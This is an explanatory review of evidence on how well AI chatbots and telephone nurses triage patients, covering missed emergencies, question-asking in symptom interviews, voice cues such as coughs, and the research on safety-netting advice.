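Much of the dispute is about the asthma patient. The three doctors in the original study judged that this patient needed to go to an emergency department immediately. The doctor who audited the replies for Fraile Navarro and colleagues disagreed, because the patient could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler. If the auditor is right, many of the 28 asthma "misses" were less serious than they appeared, although waiting 24–48 hours might still be too long. If the three doctors are right, all the models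 have trouble with the same patient. The auditor rated 20 of 23 sampled replies as safe, but one doctor's view of a small, hand-picked sample is weak evidence of safety.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues have become more cautious. In the title of an earlier version of their paper, they blamed the evaluation format and "not model capability". They have since changed that phrase to "not only model capability".

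### What the original researchers and OpenAI replied

Ramaswamy and colleagues had answered some of these objections during peer review, before the replication appeared. They said they chose the forced letter so that responses would be easy to score consistently, and acknowledged in the paper that it ruled out hedged advice. They accepted that the emergency sample was small, but argued that the failures were unambiguous and could harm patients. They also expected chatbots to do no better in real use, because patients give less complete information than the vignettes do. That worry is reasonable, but a chatbot can ask for missing information, which the test did not allow.

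OpenAI objected to the study's method. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company told Medical Economics that it had built ChatGPT Health for conversations with follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people could use it at the time. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reports a similar objection, that the study did not represent how people use ChatGPT.

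These objections would be stronger if OpenAI had published a miss rate from realistic conversations. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reports that the newer GPT-5.5 Instant is better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. Physicians who compared its answers with those of older models and other physicians found fewer missed red flags. But the announcement gives no under-triage rate, so readers cannot tell how much of the original problem remains.

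### Poor judgement or too little caution?

An assistant can miss an emergency because it underestimates the danger or because it recommends hospital only when nearly certain. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, using the vignettes from the ChatGPT Health study. They asked each model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation.

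The models were good at ranking patients by danger. They assigned a higher probability to a randomly chosen emergency than to a randomly chosen non-emergency 95–99% of the time. Their recommendations were also safer than ChatGPT Health's. Without instructions about caution, GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro caught 94–100% of the emergencies and sent 12–28% of the other patients to hospital unnecessarily. ChatGPT Health had caught 48%, with about 10% false alarms.

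The researchers then told the models how much worse a missed emergency was than an unnecessary referral, which sets a threshold for referral as in a telephone protocol. When told that a miss was five or ten times as bad, GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, caught about 50% more emergencies with no increase in false alarms. If ChatGPT Health responds the same way, OpenAI could have prevented many of its misses by adding one sentence to its instructions.

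ChatGPT Health probably had another fault besides a badly placed threshold. At the same rate of false alarms, GPT-5-mini's probability estimates should have identified more emergencies than ChatGPT Health did. The researchers could not investigate further because the tested version was no longer available and OpenAI had not disclosed the instructions it ran on. Instructions work better on some models than on others. When told to be more cautious or less cautious, the Claude models changed in the requested direction, but by less than the researchers had specified.

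The high catch rates come from the same four emergency vignettes as the original 52%. They show that newer models handle these two patients better, at least when the only question is whether to send them to hospital.

### Psychiatric emergencies

The miss rate was lower in a study with a much broader set of emergencies. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 vignettes, a quarter of them emergencies. The cases included psychosis, eating disorders, drug withdrawal and confusion as well as suicide risk. A language model wrote the vignettes, a psychiatrist checked them, and another language model turned each one into a long, complete message from the patient or someone close to them.

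The chatbots under-triaged in 23 of 415 responses to emergencies (5.5%, 95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%), each time by recommending assessment within 24–48 hours. The rate was 8.1% when the researchers instead defined emergencies as cases that at least three-quarters of clinicians had rated as emergencies.

The low miss rate came with frequent over-triage. Of the 786 errors, 763 were too urgent. The chatbots sent 48% of patients who could have waited a day or two for immediate assessment, and they over-triaged 80% of those who needed to be seen within a week. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. The chatbots ranked the cases in much the same order but set the boundaries between categories differently. This supports the view that the miss rate depends on caution as well as medical knowledge.

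The chatbots identified 96% of emergencies when they replied with a one-sentence recommendation and 94% when they chose a letter, so free text did not increase missed emergencies here. One possible reason is that the prompt asked them to state when the patient should be seen, and a single sentence leaves little room for several conditional instructions.

The missed cases resemble the asthma failure. The chatbots often recognised that a patient was deteriorating badly, but treated the absence of a well-known warning sign, such as suicidal intent, as a reason to wait. They stated high confidence in all 23 missed cases, so their confidence did not help identify the mistakes. ChatGPT Health's confidence was similarly uninformative, averaging 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones.

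Weilnhammer and colleagues tested the underlying models through a programming interface, so their results do not cover safeguards that a company adds to its product. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested one such safeguard, a banner in ChatGPT Health that links to a suicide crisis line. The banner appeared for only 4 of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, and more reliably for a patient with no method in mind than for patients who had one. A product can therefore fail to offer the right help even when its model identifies a crisis.

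Three of the psychiatric study's researchers work for Microsoft, which also paid for the clinicians' ratings. Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, was not among the 15 chatbots.

### The same symptoms in women and men

Average miss rates can hide differences between patients. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave three models the same description of a two-week headache with blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes, changing only the patient's stated age and gender. The table shows how often each model recommended going to an emergency department, with 30 runs for each patient.

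| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Man, 25 | 23% | 97% | 67% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73% |
| Man, 38 | 33% | 100% | 93% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

Wong attributes this to the models settling on a diagnosis before judging urgency. Young women are more likely than men to have idiopathic intracranial hypertension, raised pressure around the brain with no identified cause. Doctors often manage it outside hospital, but it can permanently damage sight. For young men, the models were more likely to consider a tumour, which led them to recommend an emergency department.

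This fits some of the results better than others. Claude named intracranial hypertension for every 25-year-old, male or female. For the men, it also nearly always listed a tumour or other mass as a possibility, and it sent them to hospital. Gemini mentioned a mass for 87% of the young women but sent none of them to hospital.

Wong did not ask clinicians to assess the patient, so the study cannot show which referral rate was right. It also exaggerates the gap between the rates, because the models could choose only an emergency department, a doctor's appointment or self-care, and many of the "appointment" answers for women recommended urgent evaluation.

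Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of gender or race in ChatGPT Health. This does not contradict Wong, because averaging over 30 scenarios could hide an effect limited to conditions that are more common in one gender. The confidence interval for the odds ratio for race ran from 0.51 to 7.53, so the study could not rule out a large effect.

### Missing tests of newer models

Developers have since replaced the models in all these studies. Nobody appears to have published under-triage rates for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Yamin and colleagues published the most recent results on the ChatGPT Health vignettes in July 2026. Newer work has mostly moved to simulated conversations. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) compares the questions different models ask when acting as triage clinicians. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) reports that models up to GPT-5.5 reliably escalated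 clear emergencies but asked too few questions when the urgency was less obvious.

The trend on the original vignettes is encouraging, but repeating them on each new model would become less and less informative. The vignettes and their correct answers are public, so developers could train on them, and two patients cannot represent the emergencies that people bring to a chatbot at night. A more useful test would include dozens of emergencies that are not obvious, use the consumer product, and score how soon it tells the patient to be seen rather than which letter it chooses.

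It would also give the same cases to nurses. None of these studies did, although Dutch triage staff have taken a similar test with written cases of ill children. Mount Sinai lists paediatric care among the subjects of its future tests. There is little evidence yet on how well an assistant would judge the urgency of a sleepy, feverish three-year-old's condition, even if his father described it perfectly.

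## Can an AI assistant find out what the patient has not said?

Written test cases give a model all the facts, but a parent seeking advice at 2 a.m. leaves some out, often because he doesn't know they matter. A nurse can fill the gaps by asking and by listening. An AI assistant can also ask, and in a large trial, versions that had to question users before diagnosing them were more accurate. Without this requirement, most models give advice before they have enough information. Telephone staff also skip essential questions, so they set a lower standard than one might expect.

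### What a nurse can hear

A voice carries information that the caller has not chosen to give. A nurse may notice that a man stops for breath mid-sentence, or that a woman's answers don't fit the questions. A child's cry in the background may sound vigorous or worryingly weak. If the caller is ringing about another adult, the nurse can ask to speak to the patient and hear any breathlessness or confusion directly. A typed message carries none of this. Someone struggling to breathe can still type a tidy sentence, and the reader won't know that it took five minutes.

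*Nurses' experiences of text-based digital triage at primary healthcare centres in Sweden* (Rydell, Jakobsson and Stjernswärd, 2025) reports interviews with six nurses who did triage by text as well as by phone. When working by text, they missed what they could hear in a patient's voice: breathing, coughing, pain and mental state. One complained that everyone with a blocked nose ticks "breathing difficulties" on the form, so the conversation has to start there. A nurse who read a patient's description of abdominal pain booked a same-day emergency appointment, but the patient did not reply until several days later.

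The nurses made up for what they couldn't hear by asking more questions and sometimes phoning the patient. When they still couldn't decide, they booked an appointment, which suggests that not hearing the patient can cause over-triage as well as under-triage. Text also had an advantage, because patients could attach photographs of wounds and rashes.

Nurses don't rely only on what callers tell them. In *Registered nurses´ views on telephone nursing for patients with respiratory tract infections*, another Swedish interview study, nurses said some callers perhaps exaggerated to get a doctor's appointment, while others said little and underestimated serious symptoms. The nurses also paid attention to background sounds, such as a spouse helping the caller.

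Both studies report what nurses think about listening, but neither measured whether it made their decisions more accurate. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because in the Dutch study of breathless callers, staff could hear the callers' voices, yet almost half of the emergencies received too low an urgency rating.

### Telephone staff also fail to ask

*Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, which Derkx, Rethans and colleagues published in 2008, found staff at Dutch out-of-hours centres skipping required questions. Trained callers rang 17 centres with invented problems and gave most of the details only if staff asked for them. They presented each of seven cases three times at each centre, making 357 calls, and no centre reported detecting a test call.

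A panel of GPs had agreed beforehand which questions each problem required. On average, staff asked 21% of these questions. They chose the right level of urgency in 58% of calls, underestimated the urgency in 41% and overestimated it in 1%.

Six of the cases formed three pairs, and the patients in each pair differed in only one important answer. In one pair, a parent asked whether to give paracetamol to a five-year-old boy who had just vomited. In the more serious version, the boy had fallen that afternoon and had a swelling on the back of his head, but the parent mentioned this only if asked about a head injury.

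| Problem | Fact revealed only if staff asked | Right advice in the version without it | Right advice in the version with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vomiting child | Head injury a few hours earlier | 96% | 2% |
| Adult with nosebleed | Several new bruises | 96% | 2% |
| Adult with fever | Irregular use of antimalarial drugs | 94% | 22% |

Patients with the hidden fact needed to be seen that evening, while those without it could stay at home. Staff told most patients in both groups to stay at home, so their high scores on the harmless versions are weak evidence of skill. Across all seven cases, they brought in only about one in ten of the patients who needed to be seen and kept more than 95% of the others at home. That gives a Youden's index below 0.1, barely better than chance.

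Asking more questions did not guarantee better advice. Staff at the most thorough centre asked 42% of the required questions, twice the average, but gave the right advice in only 52% of calls. Some staff learned the crucial fact but misjudged it. One told a caller with a nosebleed and bruises to see a doctor the following week because there might be "something wrong with your blood".

Derkx and colleagues designed these cases to expose poor questioning, and most Dutch centres have since adopted decision software, so the figures don't describe telephone triage today. Their callers rang between 7 and 9 p.m., and staff may behave differently in the small hours.

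### Which questions are worth asking?

A question can improve triage only if one of its possible answers would change the disposition. Suppose a service arranges for a vomiting child to be seen when the chance of a serious problem is above 5%. If the chance is 3% before any questions, the child stays at home. Suppose also that one in ten of these children has had a recent fall, and that 20% of those who fell have a serious problem, compared with about 1% of the rest. Asking about a fall puts one child in ten above the threshold and catches about two-thirds of the serious problems. If the answers to a question could only move the risk to 2% or 4%, every child would still stay at home.

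Choosing which question to ask is harder when facts matter in combination. A feverish child who is either sleepy or drinking little might fall just below the threshold, while one who is both could be above it. A system that considers each question separately might ask about neither. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, make the general point that picking the most informative question at each step does not always produce the best interview.

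They also argue that language models are badly suited to finding symptoms a patient has not mentioned. Training teaches a model to continue text and to produce answers that users like. Neither aim penalizes a missed emergency more than a false alarm or directs the model's attention to unmentioned symptoms, so the model tends to respond as if those symptoms were absent.

Sivanathan and colleagues cite a test by Auger and Scott that used 1,000 simulated headache consultations. Models indicated that they could not yet decide in 5.2% of cases when given the patient's complete history, and in 13.8% when given only 20% of it. They did not list a wider range of possible diagnoses with less history, although a clinician with so little information should consider more.

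### Advice before questions

In *CARE-BENCH*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) tested whether models ask for more information when they need it. They rebuilt 500 cases from existing medical conversations and messages so that each patient's information arrived in up to three rounds. In each round, the model received everything the patient had disclosed so far and wrote a reply. The correct action could be to ask for missing information, advise self-care or monitoring, or recommend non-urgent or urgent care.

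The main results cover 11 models and 269 rounds that the researchers kept back for testing. Each model answered every round twice. In the "unprompted" test it received only the patient's words. In the "prompted" test it also received a short instruction to be brief and safe, state the next action, and ask questions only when it needed the answers to choose that action.

Asking was the right step in 74 rounds, so the 11 models made 814 such decisions in each test. The instruction in the prompted test raised the share of these decisions in which the models asked from 19.0% to 33.5%. It also increased their most common mistake, recommending a non-urgent appointment too soon, from 282 decisions to 338.

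Models chose the right action more often once patients had disclosed everything. On the public half of the test, prompted models were right in 74% of final rounds and 58% of all rounds. They got every round right in only 35% of cases. A test that uses only complete descriptions would miss most of the errors made in earlier rounds.

The models differed greatly in how often they missed urgent cases. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care in 9.8% of the 51 urgent rounds, while HuatuoGPT-o1, a small medical model, failed in 56.9%. GPT-5.5 also recommended professional care in 57% of the rounds where the patient did not need it or had not yet said enough.

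The 19.0% probably understates how often the models asked questions. An AI model, GPT-5.5, assigned each reply to one action and counted replies that both recommended a doctor and asked questions as recommendations. Some patients would answer the questions and continue the conversation, but Hua and colleagues count such replies as errors because others would stop at the recommendation. Two human reviewers checked 120 of GPT-5.5's decisions and agreed with 95% and 85% of them.

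A limit of 300 tokens, or about 225 words, cut some replies short, especially HuatuoGPT-o1's, of which 500 out of 538 were incomplete. Up to 157 of those 500 might have been correct with a higher limit, so the model's measured miss rate may be too high.

The cases were also artificial: GPT-5.5 helped to write them, and reconstructed patients probably express themselves more clearly than real ones. In nearly all the rounds where the correct step was to ask a question, the researchers chose that answer by reasoning about what information was missing, and another clinician might have been willing to advise sooner. The models never received replies to their own questions, because the researchers had decided in advance what the patient would disclose next. The benchmark can therefore measure whether models ask questions, but not how good those questions are.

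### What users say and what they take away

An assistant that doesn't ask questions depends on what the user volunteers. Bean, Payne and colleagues studied this with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Each participant received one or two of ten written scenarios and responded as if the symptoms were their own. They chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

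The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and they mostly used a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's.

| | Models given the full scenario | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Right disposition | 56.3% | under 44.2% |
| At least one relevant condition named | 94.9% | under 34.5% |

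People who used a chatbot chose the right disposition no more often than the control group. They were worse at naming a relevant condition; the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

The models nearly always named a relevant condition when they had the full scenario, but did so in only 66–73% of conversations with people, partly because users left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of these conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of the 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Participants had all these facts in writing, so they must have overlooked them or thought them unimportant. A real patient might not have noticed them.

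The rest of the loss came from users leaving out relevant conditions that the models had mentioned. The models mentioned at least one in about two-thirds of conversations, but only about one-third of users' final answers included one. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were correct, so they did little better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

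Two participants were given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, and both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but only the second participant said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is an important difference. GPT-4o could have asked the first participant how quickly the headache had started. Even without an answer, a severe headache with a stiff neck was reason enough for more urgent advice.

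These results are partly out of date, because the researchers collected the data between August and October 2024 and all three models are far behind current ones. The participants were also acting, so they didn't feel the symptoms or the fear. A newer model would probably judge the same messages better, but it would still have to get the missing facts from the user.

The study also casts doubt on tests that use simulated patients. When the researchers replaced participants with a language model playing the patient, 57.3% of the dispositions were correct, well above the human result. The simulation also predicted poorly which scenarios real people would find difficult.

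### Assistants that interview first

More recent trials have used people with real symptoms. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google symptom interviewer with Fitbit users in the United States between June 2025 and April 2026. It randomly assigned participants to one of five versions, and 13,917 people completed at least one conversation. One version let the user lead, much like an ordinary chatbot. The other four had to draw out more information, two by covering the standard topics of a medical history and two by choosing their own questions.

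The researchers compared the assistants' suggestions with diagnoses that participants said a clinician had given them. The four versions that asked questions were on average 28% more accurate than the user-led one. The versions that covered the standard topics included the right diagnosis in their top five in 78% of cases, compared with 72% for the versions that chose their own questions. That difference could easily be due to chance, so a developer may not need to fix the questions in advance to get an accurate diagnosis.

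This weakens the argument that training makes language models unsuited to interviewing, because the five versions of SymptomAI differed only in their instructions. Sivanathan and colleagues accept that a deliberate interview helps, but say developers must add it. The contrast with CARE-Bench supports them. CARE-Bench's instruction let each model judge whether it needed more information, and the models usually decided that they didn't, whereas SymptomAI's instructions took that decision away from the model. Current models may therefore be better at asking questions than at recognising when to ask, though the two studies used different models and measured different things.

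Breda and colleagues measured diagnosis but not urgency, so their trial cannot show whether an interview prevents under-triage. Only 1,228 participants reported a clinician's diagnosis, and some may have remembered it wrongly. Clinicians who read the same conversations produced less accurate lists of diagnoses than the AI, but they could not ask their own questions. Nearly two-thirds of the roughly 40,000 people who enrolled never completed a conversation. A frightened parent may also give up on a long interview, especially if the assistant gives no urgent warning until the end.

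Google's AMIE system has interviewed real patients under closer supervision. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, invited patients at a Boston clinic to chat with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. The system tracks what information is still missing and chooses its questions to fill those gaps. Before suggesting diagnoses, it summarises the information it has gathered so that the patient can correct any errors.

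One hundred adults completed a chat with AMIE, and its list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases. A doctor watched every conversation and never had to stop one. However, clinic staff had already excluded anyone who needed emergency care, and patients could not take part on a mobile phone. The study is good evidence that patients will answer an AI's questions, but it could not test whether those questions would uncover an emergency at night.

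*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compares structured interviewers with a minimally prompted chatbot. It too concerns people who already have an appointment, whereas a night-time user needs to know whether to seek care at all.

### Listening for coughs

A voice assistant could recover some of the information that text leaves out, but only if it analyses the sound as well as the words. In *From Sound to Symptom*, Laud, Mahal and Mukherjee (2026) describe HealthCUES, a system built by their company, Hippocratic AI. It monitors a conversation for coughs and prompts the assistant to ask about them. It doesn't prompt the assistant if the cough has just been discussed, so that the assistant doesn't repeat the question.

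Researchers tested HealthCUES on 847 recordings and scored it with F1, which combines missed detections and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1. It scored 0.93 for detecting coughs and 0.89 for identifying dry ones, but only 0.55 for wet coughs and 0.23 for barking ones. A barking cough is a classic sign of croup, a childhood illness that narrows the airway, so this is a serious weakness for parents' calls. Barking coughs were rare in the data, so their score is also uncertain.

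HealthCUES does not yet detect wheezing or laboured breathing, though Laud and colleagues list this detection as future work. Three nurses tried the system in six scenarios and found its questions appropriate, but the trial was too small to show whether the system improves triage.

*SpeechMedAssist* (2026) trained a speech model to notice coughs that patients haven't mentioned. Its developers inserted recorded coughs into about 2,000 artificial consultations and removed any earlier mention of coughing, so that the model had to learn from the sound. Real coughs over a poor phone line may be harder to recognise, and coughing is only one of the cues that nurses listen for.

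### Asking about a feverish three-year-old

Someone who asks on another person's behalf can report only what they have seen or been told. CARE-Bench offers weak evidence that models do worse in this situation. With the short instruction, models chose the right action in 47% of decisions when a parent asked about a child, compared with 59% when patients wrote for themselves. They missed 66% of urgent cases when parents wrote and 22% when patients did. But parents wrote in only 23 rounds, and the published percentages suggest that four were urgent, so the gap may be due to those particular cases.

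One case in the undercover test of Dutch centres was a five-year-old with a fever, and the GPs' panel agreed on 11 questions that staff should ask. The list was a research standard, not official fever guidance, and a three-year-old may not be able to answer some of the questions. It still shows how much a father might leave out. The right-hand column adds what he would have to do to answer.

| Question | What the father must do |
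|---|---|
| How is the child behaving now? | Rouse him and watch how he responds |
| How high is his temperature? | Measure it |
| Has he had a fit? | Remember, or ask whoever was with him |
| Is he in pain anywhere? | Ask him and watch for signs of pain |
| Does he have a headache, or has he had one? | Ask him, though he may not be able to say |
| Can he touch his forehead to his knees, or kiss his knees? | Help him to try |
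| Is he breathless, or is his chest or tummy drawing in? | Uncover his chest and watch |
| How much has he drunk in the past 12 hours? | Estimate |
| When did he last pass urine? | Remember, or check his nappy |
| Does he have a rash? | Undress him and look under a good light |
| Has he been abroad recently? | Remember |

The father wrote in his first message that the child had a fever, was sleepy and was drinking little. That partly answers three of the 11 questions and leaves eight unanswered. Dutch staff asked about three of the 11 on average. They gave the right advice in every call about this child, but only because the researchers had written a case in which home care was appropriate.

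An AI assistant can easily ask all 11 questions, but a list that long might overwhelm a tired parent. It would do better to start with the few that could reveal immediate danger, such as how the child is breathing and whether he wakes properly, and ask the father to check before it says anything reassuring. If the father replies "he seems fine", the assistant can't tell whether he woke the child or glanced in from the doorway. A nurse can stay on the line while the father goes to the bedroom, and listen as the child wakes.

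## What is safety-netting, and does it work?

Safety-netting prepares the father to notice if the feverish child gets worse two hours after the advice, and to know what to do then. Clinicians widely regard it as good practice, but they often leave out the details that would make it useful, and there is little evidence on whether it prevents serious harm.

### From the doctor's doubts to the parent's plan

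Roger Neighbour, a British GP, introduced the term "safety-netting" in his 1987 book *The Inner Consultation*. *Optimising GPs' communication of advice to facilitate patients' self-care and prompt follow-up* (Friedemann Smith, Lunn and colleagues, 2022) describes it as three questions a GP asks after making a preliminary diagnosis: what to expect if the diagnosis is right, what would show that it is wrong, and what to do in that case. A nurse who thinks the feverish three-year-old has a cold would expect him to drink more and become livelier over the next day or two. If he became hard to wake, she would know something else was going on and would want an ambulance.

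Neighbour meant the questions for the clinician, but the parent sees the child at 4 a.m. and so needs the answers. *Development of a tool for coding safety-netting behaviours in primary care* (Edwards, Ridd and colleagues, 2019) therefore counts only conditional statements as safety-netting advice, mostly in the form "if x happens then do y". An appointment that goes ahead whatever happens counts as follow-up.

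Complete advice has six parts:

- **Uncertainty.** The clinician admits that the assessment could be wrong or that the illness could change. A parent who hears "it's only a virus" has less reason to look again.
- **Red flags.** The clinician names the signs that matter for this problem.
- **Time.** The patient learns how long to wait before checking again or seeking help, even if nothing dramatic happens.
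- **Route.** The patient learns which number to ring or where to go at that hour.
- **Understanding.** The clinician checks that the patient could carry out the plan.
- **Record.** The clinician writes the advice down, so that the next person to take a call knows what the patient has already heard.

Telephone nurses give safety-netting advice at the end of the call. According to *The telephone nursing dialogue process*, the nurse should describe the warning signs that call for a new assessment, say whom to contact, and invite the caller to ring again if the symptoms get worse or don't improve. Some nurses also over-triage doubtful cases as a form of safety-netting, instead of relying on the caller to notice a change.

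The NHS's standing instruction to parents is to ring 111 again, or 999 in an emergency, but it doesn't include a time frame for calling. The GPs who set the standard for the undercover test of Dutch out-of-hours centres wanted more detail, and listed five to nine pieces of home-care and safety-netting advice that staff should give for each problem.

### What clinicians tell patients

By 2013, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, and its Scottish counterpart recommended safety-netting for acutely ill young children. But *The safety netting behaviour of first contact clinicians* reports that little was known about what clinicians told parents. Researchers have since studied recordings and records of consultations, mostly with adults who saw or phoned a GP.

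In *Safety-netting communication during telephone consultations*, Edwards, Caddick and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings of 96 calls between GPs and adult patients in south-west England. In *Safety-netting advice documentation in out-of-hours primary care*, Edwards, Finnikin and colleagues (2024) read 1,886 records of adult patients from a single provider in Birmingham, covering telephone calls, home visits and treatment centres. Both teams counted advice as specific if it named a length of time or a new symptom, such as coughing up blood.

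| | Recorded GP calls, 2023–24 | Out-of-hours records, 2013–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts with any safety-netting advice | 60% | 78% (69% of telephone contacts) |
| Advice that was at least partly specific | 65% | 47% |
| Advice with no timescale | 65% | 80% |
| Contacts with a time limit, where the advice covered persistent symptoms | 17 of 23 | 124 of 622 |
| Contacts with written advice for the patient | 4 | 3 |

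The two columns measure slightly different things. Where notes were available for the recorded calls, GPs had written down their advice in only 64% of the consultations in which they gave any. If out-of-hours clinicians were similar, they gave advice more often than their records show, and may have told patients "if it's no better by Friday" but written "if no better". Still, when the record has no time limit, the next nurse can't tell from it how long the patient was told to wait.

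Some omissions were reasonable. GPs arranged follow-up more often than they gave safety-netting advice, and 92 of the 96 calls contained one or the other. But GPs gave safety-netting advice for 51% of the problems they dealt with first in a call and only 22% of those they dealt with third or later. Advice at the end of a call was usually generic, along the lines of "any problems, ring back".

Out-of-hours advice was also often vague about where to seek help. In 22% of the out-of-hours records with safety-netting advice, the advice was to seek "medical help" or something similar, with no service named. A patient at 2 a.m. would still face the same decision that prompted the first call.

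Neither study included children. The closest evidence on calls about a feverish child comes from the undercover test of Dutch centres. According to *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, staff gave an average of 40% of the required home-care and safety-netting advice. For the five-year-old with a fever, they gave 36% of nine items, or about three. They chose the right disposition in all of those calls, so a service can judge urgency correctly and still leave a parent poorly prepared for a change in the child's condition.

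Clinicians seem least comfortable admitting uncertainty. *Safety netting advice for respiratory tract infections in out-of-hours primary care* reports on 77 filmed consultations, most of which contained no discussion of uncertainty. Doctors gave proper safety-netting advice in 26 consultations, limited advice in 33 and none in 18. They gave proper advice to 71% of patients who received an immediate or delayed antibiotic prescription, but to only 25% of the others.

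Doctors in a children's emergency department, however, discussed safety-netting more often with families who left without antibiotics (91%) than with those who left with them (69%), according to *Parental and physician’s point-of-view towards antibiotic prescriptions and discharge conversations*. Safety-netting came up in 60 of the 70 conversations, but most parents still wanted more detail about the specific symptoms to watch for.

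### Do people remember the advice and act on it?

After the recorded GP calls, Edwards and colleagues asked patients whether the doctor had said what to do if the problem got worse or didn't improve. Of 55 patients who had received this advice, 38 (69%) said yes, but so did 13 (37%) of the 35 who hadn't. Some of the 38 may therefore have assumed the doctor had given the advice without remembering it. The question also didn't test whether they remembered which symptoms to look for.

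Patients' reports of understanding are no more reliable. In *Understanding of and adherence to advice after telephone counselling by nurse*, Hansen and Hunskaar (2011) interviewed 100 people who had received only advice from a Norwegian out-of-hours nurse, and 99 said they had understood it. People who misunderstand an instruction usually don't know it, so checking understanding means asking the caller to explain the plan rather than asking whether it was clear.

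Satisfaction is also a poor guide. Westin, Svensson and colleagues (2026), in *Parents’ experiences of telephone nursing when their child has a fever*, surveyed 113 parents who had rung Sweden's nurse line about a child under six. About 65% had received self-care advice and 92% were satisfied with the result. Of 12 parents interviewed, several valued having a clear plan, but one thought the nurse's advice was wrong and forgave her because she was kind. Parents could also forgive a friendly chatbot for advice they thought was wrong.

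Parents may also have their own idea of what "worse" means. The mothers interviewed for *Understanding Childhood Fever* mainly judged how serious a fever was by how high the temperature was, whether medicine brought it down, and whether the child seemed weak. Only one mentioned petechiae, tiny spots of bleeding under the skin that can be a sign of serious infection. A parent told to ring back "if he gets worse" may therefore keep checking the child's temperature but not look for these spots.

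But telling parents which signs to look for does not always get a child to a doctor sooner. *Understanding parents' decisions to seek care for children with serious bacterial infections* describes parents whose children had needed hospital treatment. Many had recognised red flags or similar changes, but work and the limited availability of their GP could still delay them. For these families, the useful part of the advice would have been how to get their child seen.

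### Does safety-netting prevent harm?

*Effectiveness of safety-netting approaches for acutely ill children* (Burvenich, Bos and colleagues, 2024) is the best summary of the evidence on children. It covers 30 studies from emergency departments, general practices and other clinics in high-income countries, and compares ways of giving advice with usual care and with each other.

Advice on paper reduced return visits, with an odds ratio of 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.63–0.87). If 20% of families would otherwise have come back, that would cut the share to about 16%. Paper advice may also have reduced antibiotic prescribing, though Burvenich and colleagues rate the certainty of that evidence as very low. Parents learned more from videos, websites and conversation than from paper.

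None of the pooled results measures missed serious illness. Fewer return visits could mean that parents felt able to look after a child with a cold, which would be a success, but some parents could also have stayed at home too long because the leaflet reassured them. The number of visits can't be used to tell these cases apart.

A trial to determine whether safety-netting works would have to be very large. Suppose one in 1,000 children whose parents receive home-care advice comes to serious harm because help arrives late, and better advice would halve that number. Researchers would need about 47,000 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The total is nearly as many children as there were calls of all kinds in the north-west England study.

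Sexton and colleagues, who ran that study, wrote in 2025 that there was little empirical evidence on how clinicians give safety-netting advice in urgent care, or on how patients experience and follow it. They still recommend clear, symptom-specific advice. This is sensible, because the advice takes a minute or two and some of the patients they counted as potentially under-triaged were probably at home, deciding whether to ring again, when their condition changed. But the case for it is based more on reasoning about how illnesses develop than on measured results.

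### A warning list is not a plan

AI assistants rarely omit warnings about danger. On 20 May 2026, Hua and colleagues told ChatGPT-5.5 "I feel dizzy" and asked what to do. The reply started with home care: sit or lie down, sip water, and eat something light. It then advised calling 911 or going to emergency care if the dizziness was new or severe, or came with any of 12 other problems, from chest pain to a head injury. It repeated many of these as warning signs from two health organisations, listed common causes, and ended with several questions about the user's symptoms.

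Each piece is reasonable, but together they are hard to follow. Read literally, the emergency advice applies to anyone whose dizziness is new, which may well include a person who has just typed "I feel dizzy", yet that person has also just read that a glass of water may help. Hua and colleagues judged that the right reply was a few questions with brief safety precautions, but the questions came last, where a dizzy reader might never reach them. The physicians who marked chatbot answers for *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) treated this as a problem in its own right, and their instructions gave the example of a critical point at the very end of an overlong reply.

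Safety-netting needs conditions about the future, such as "Ring a doctor if you are still dizzy in an hour." The assistant can't settle these by asking a question. "Call 911 if you have chest pain" concerns the present, so the assistant could have asked about chest pain and used the answer. The dizziness reply has a dozen conditions about the present and none about the future. It tells the user to rest until the dizziness passes, without saying what to do if it doesn't.

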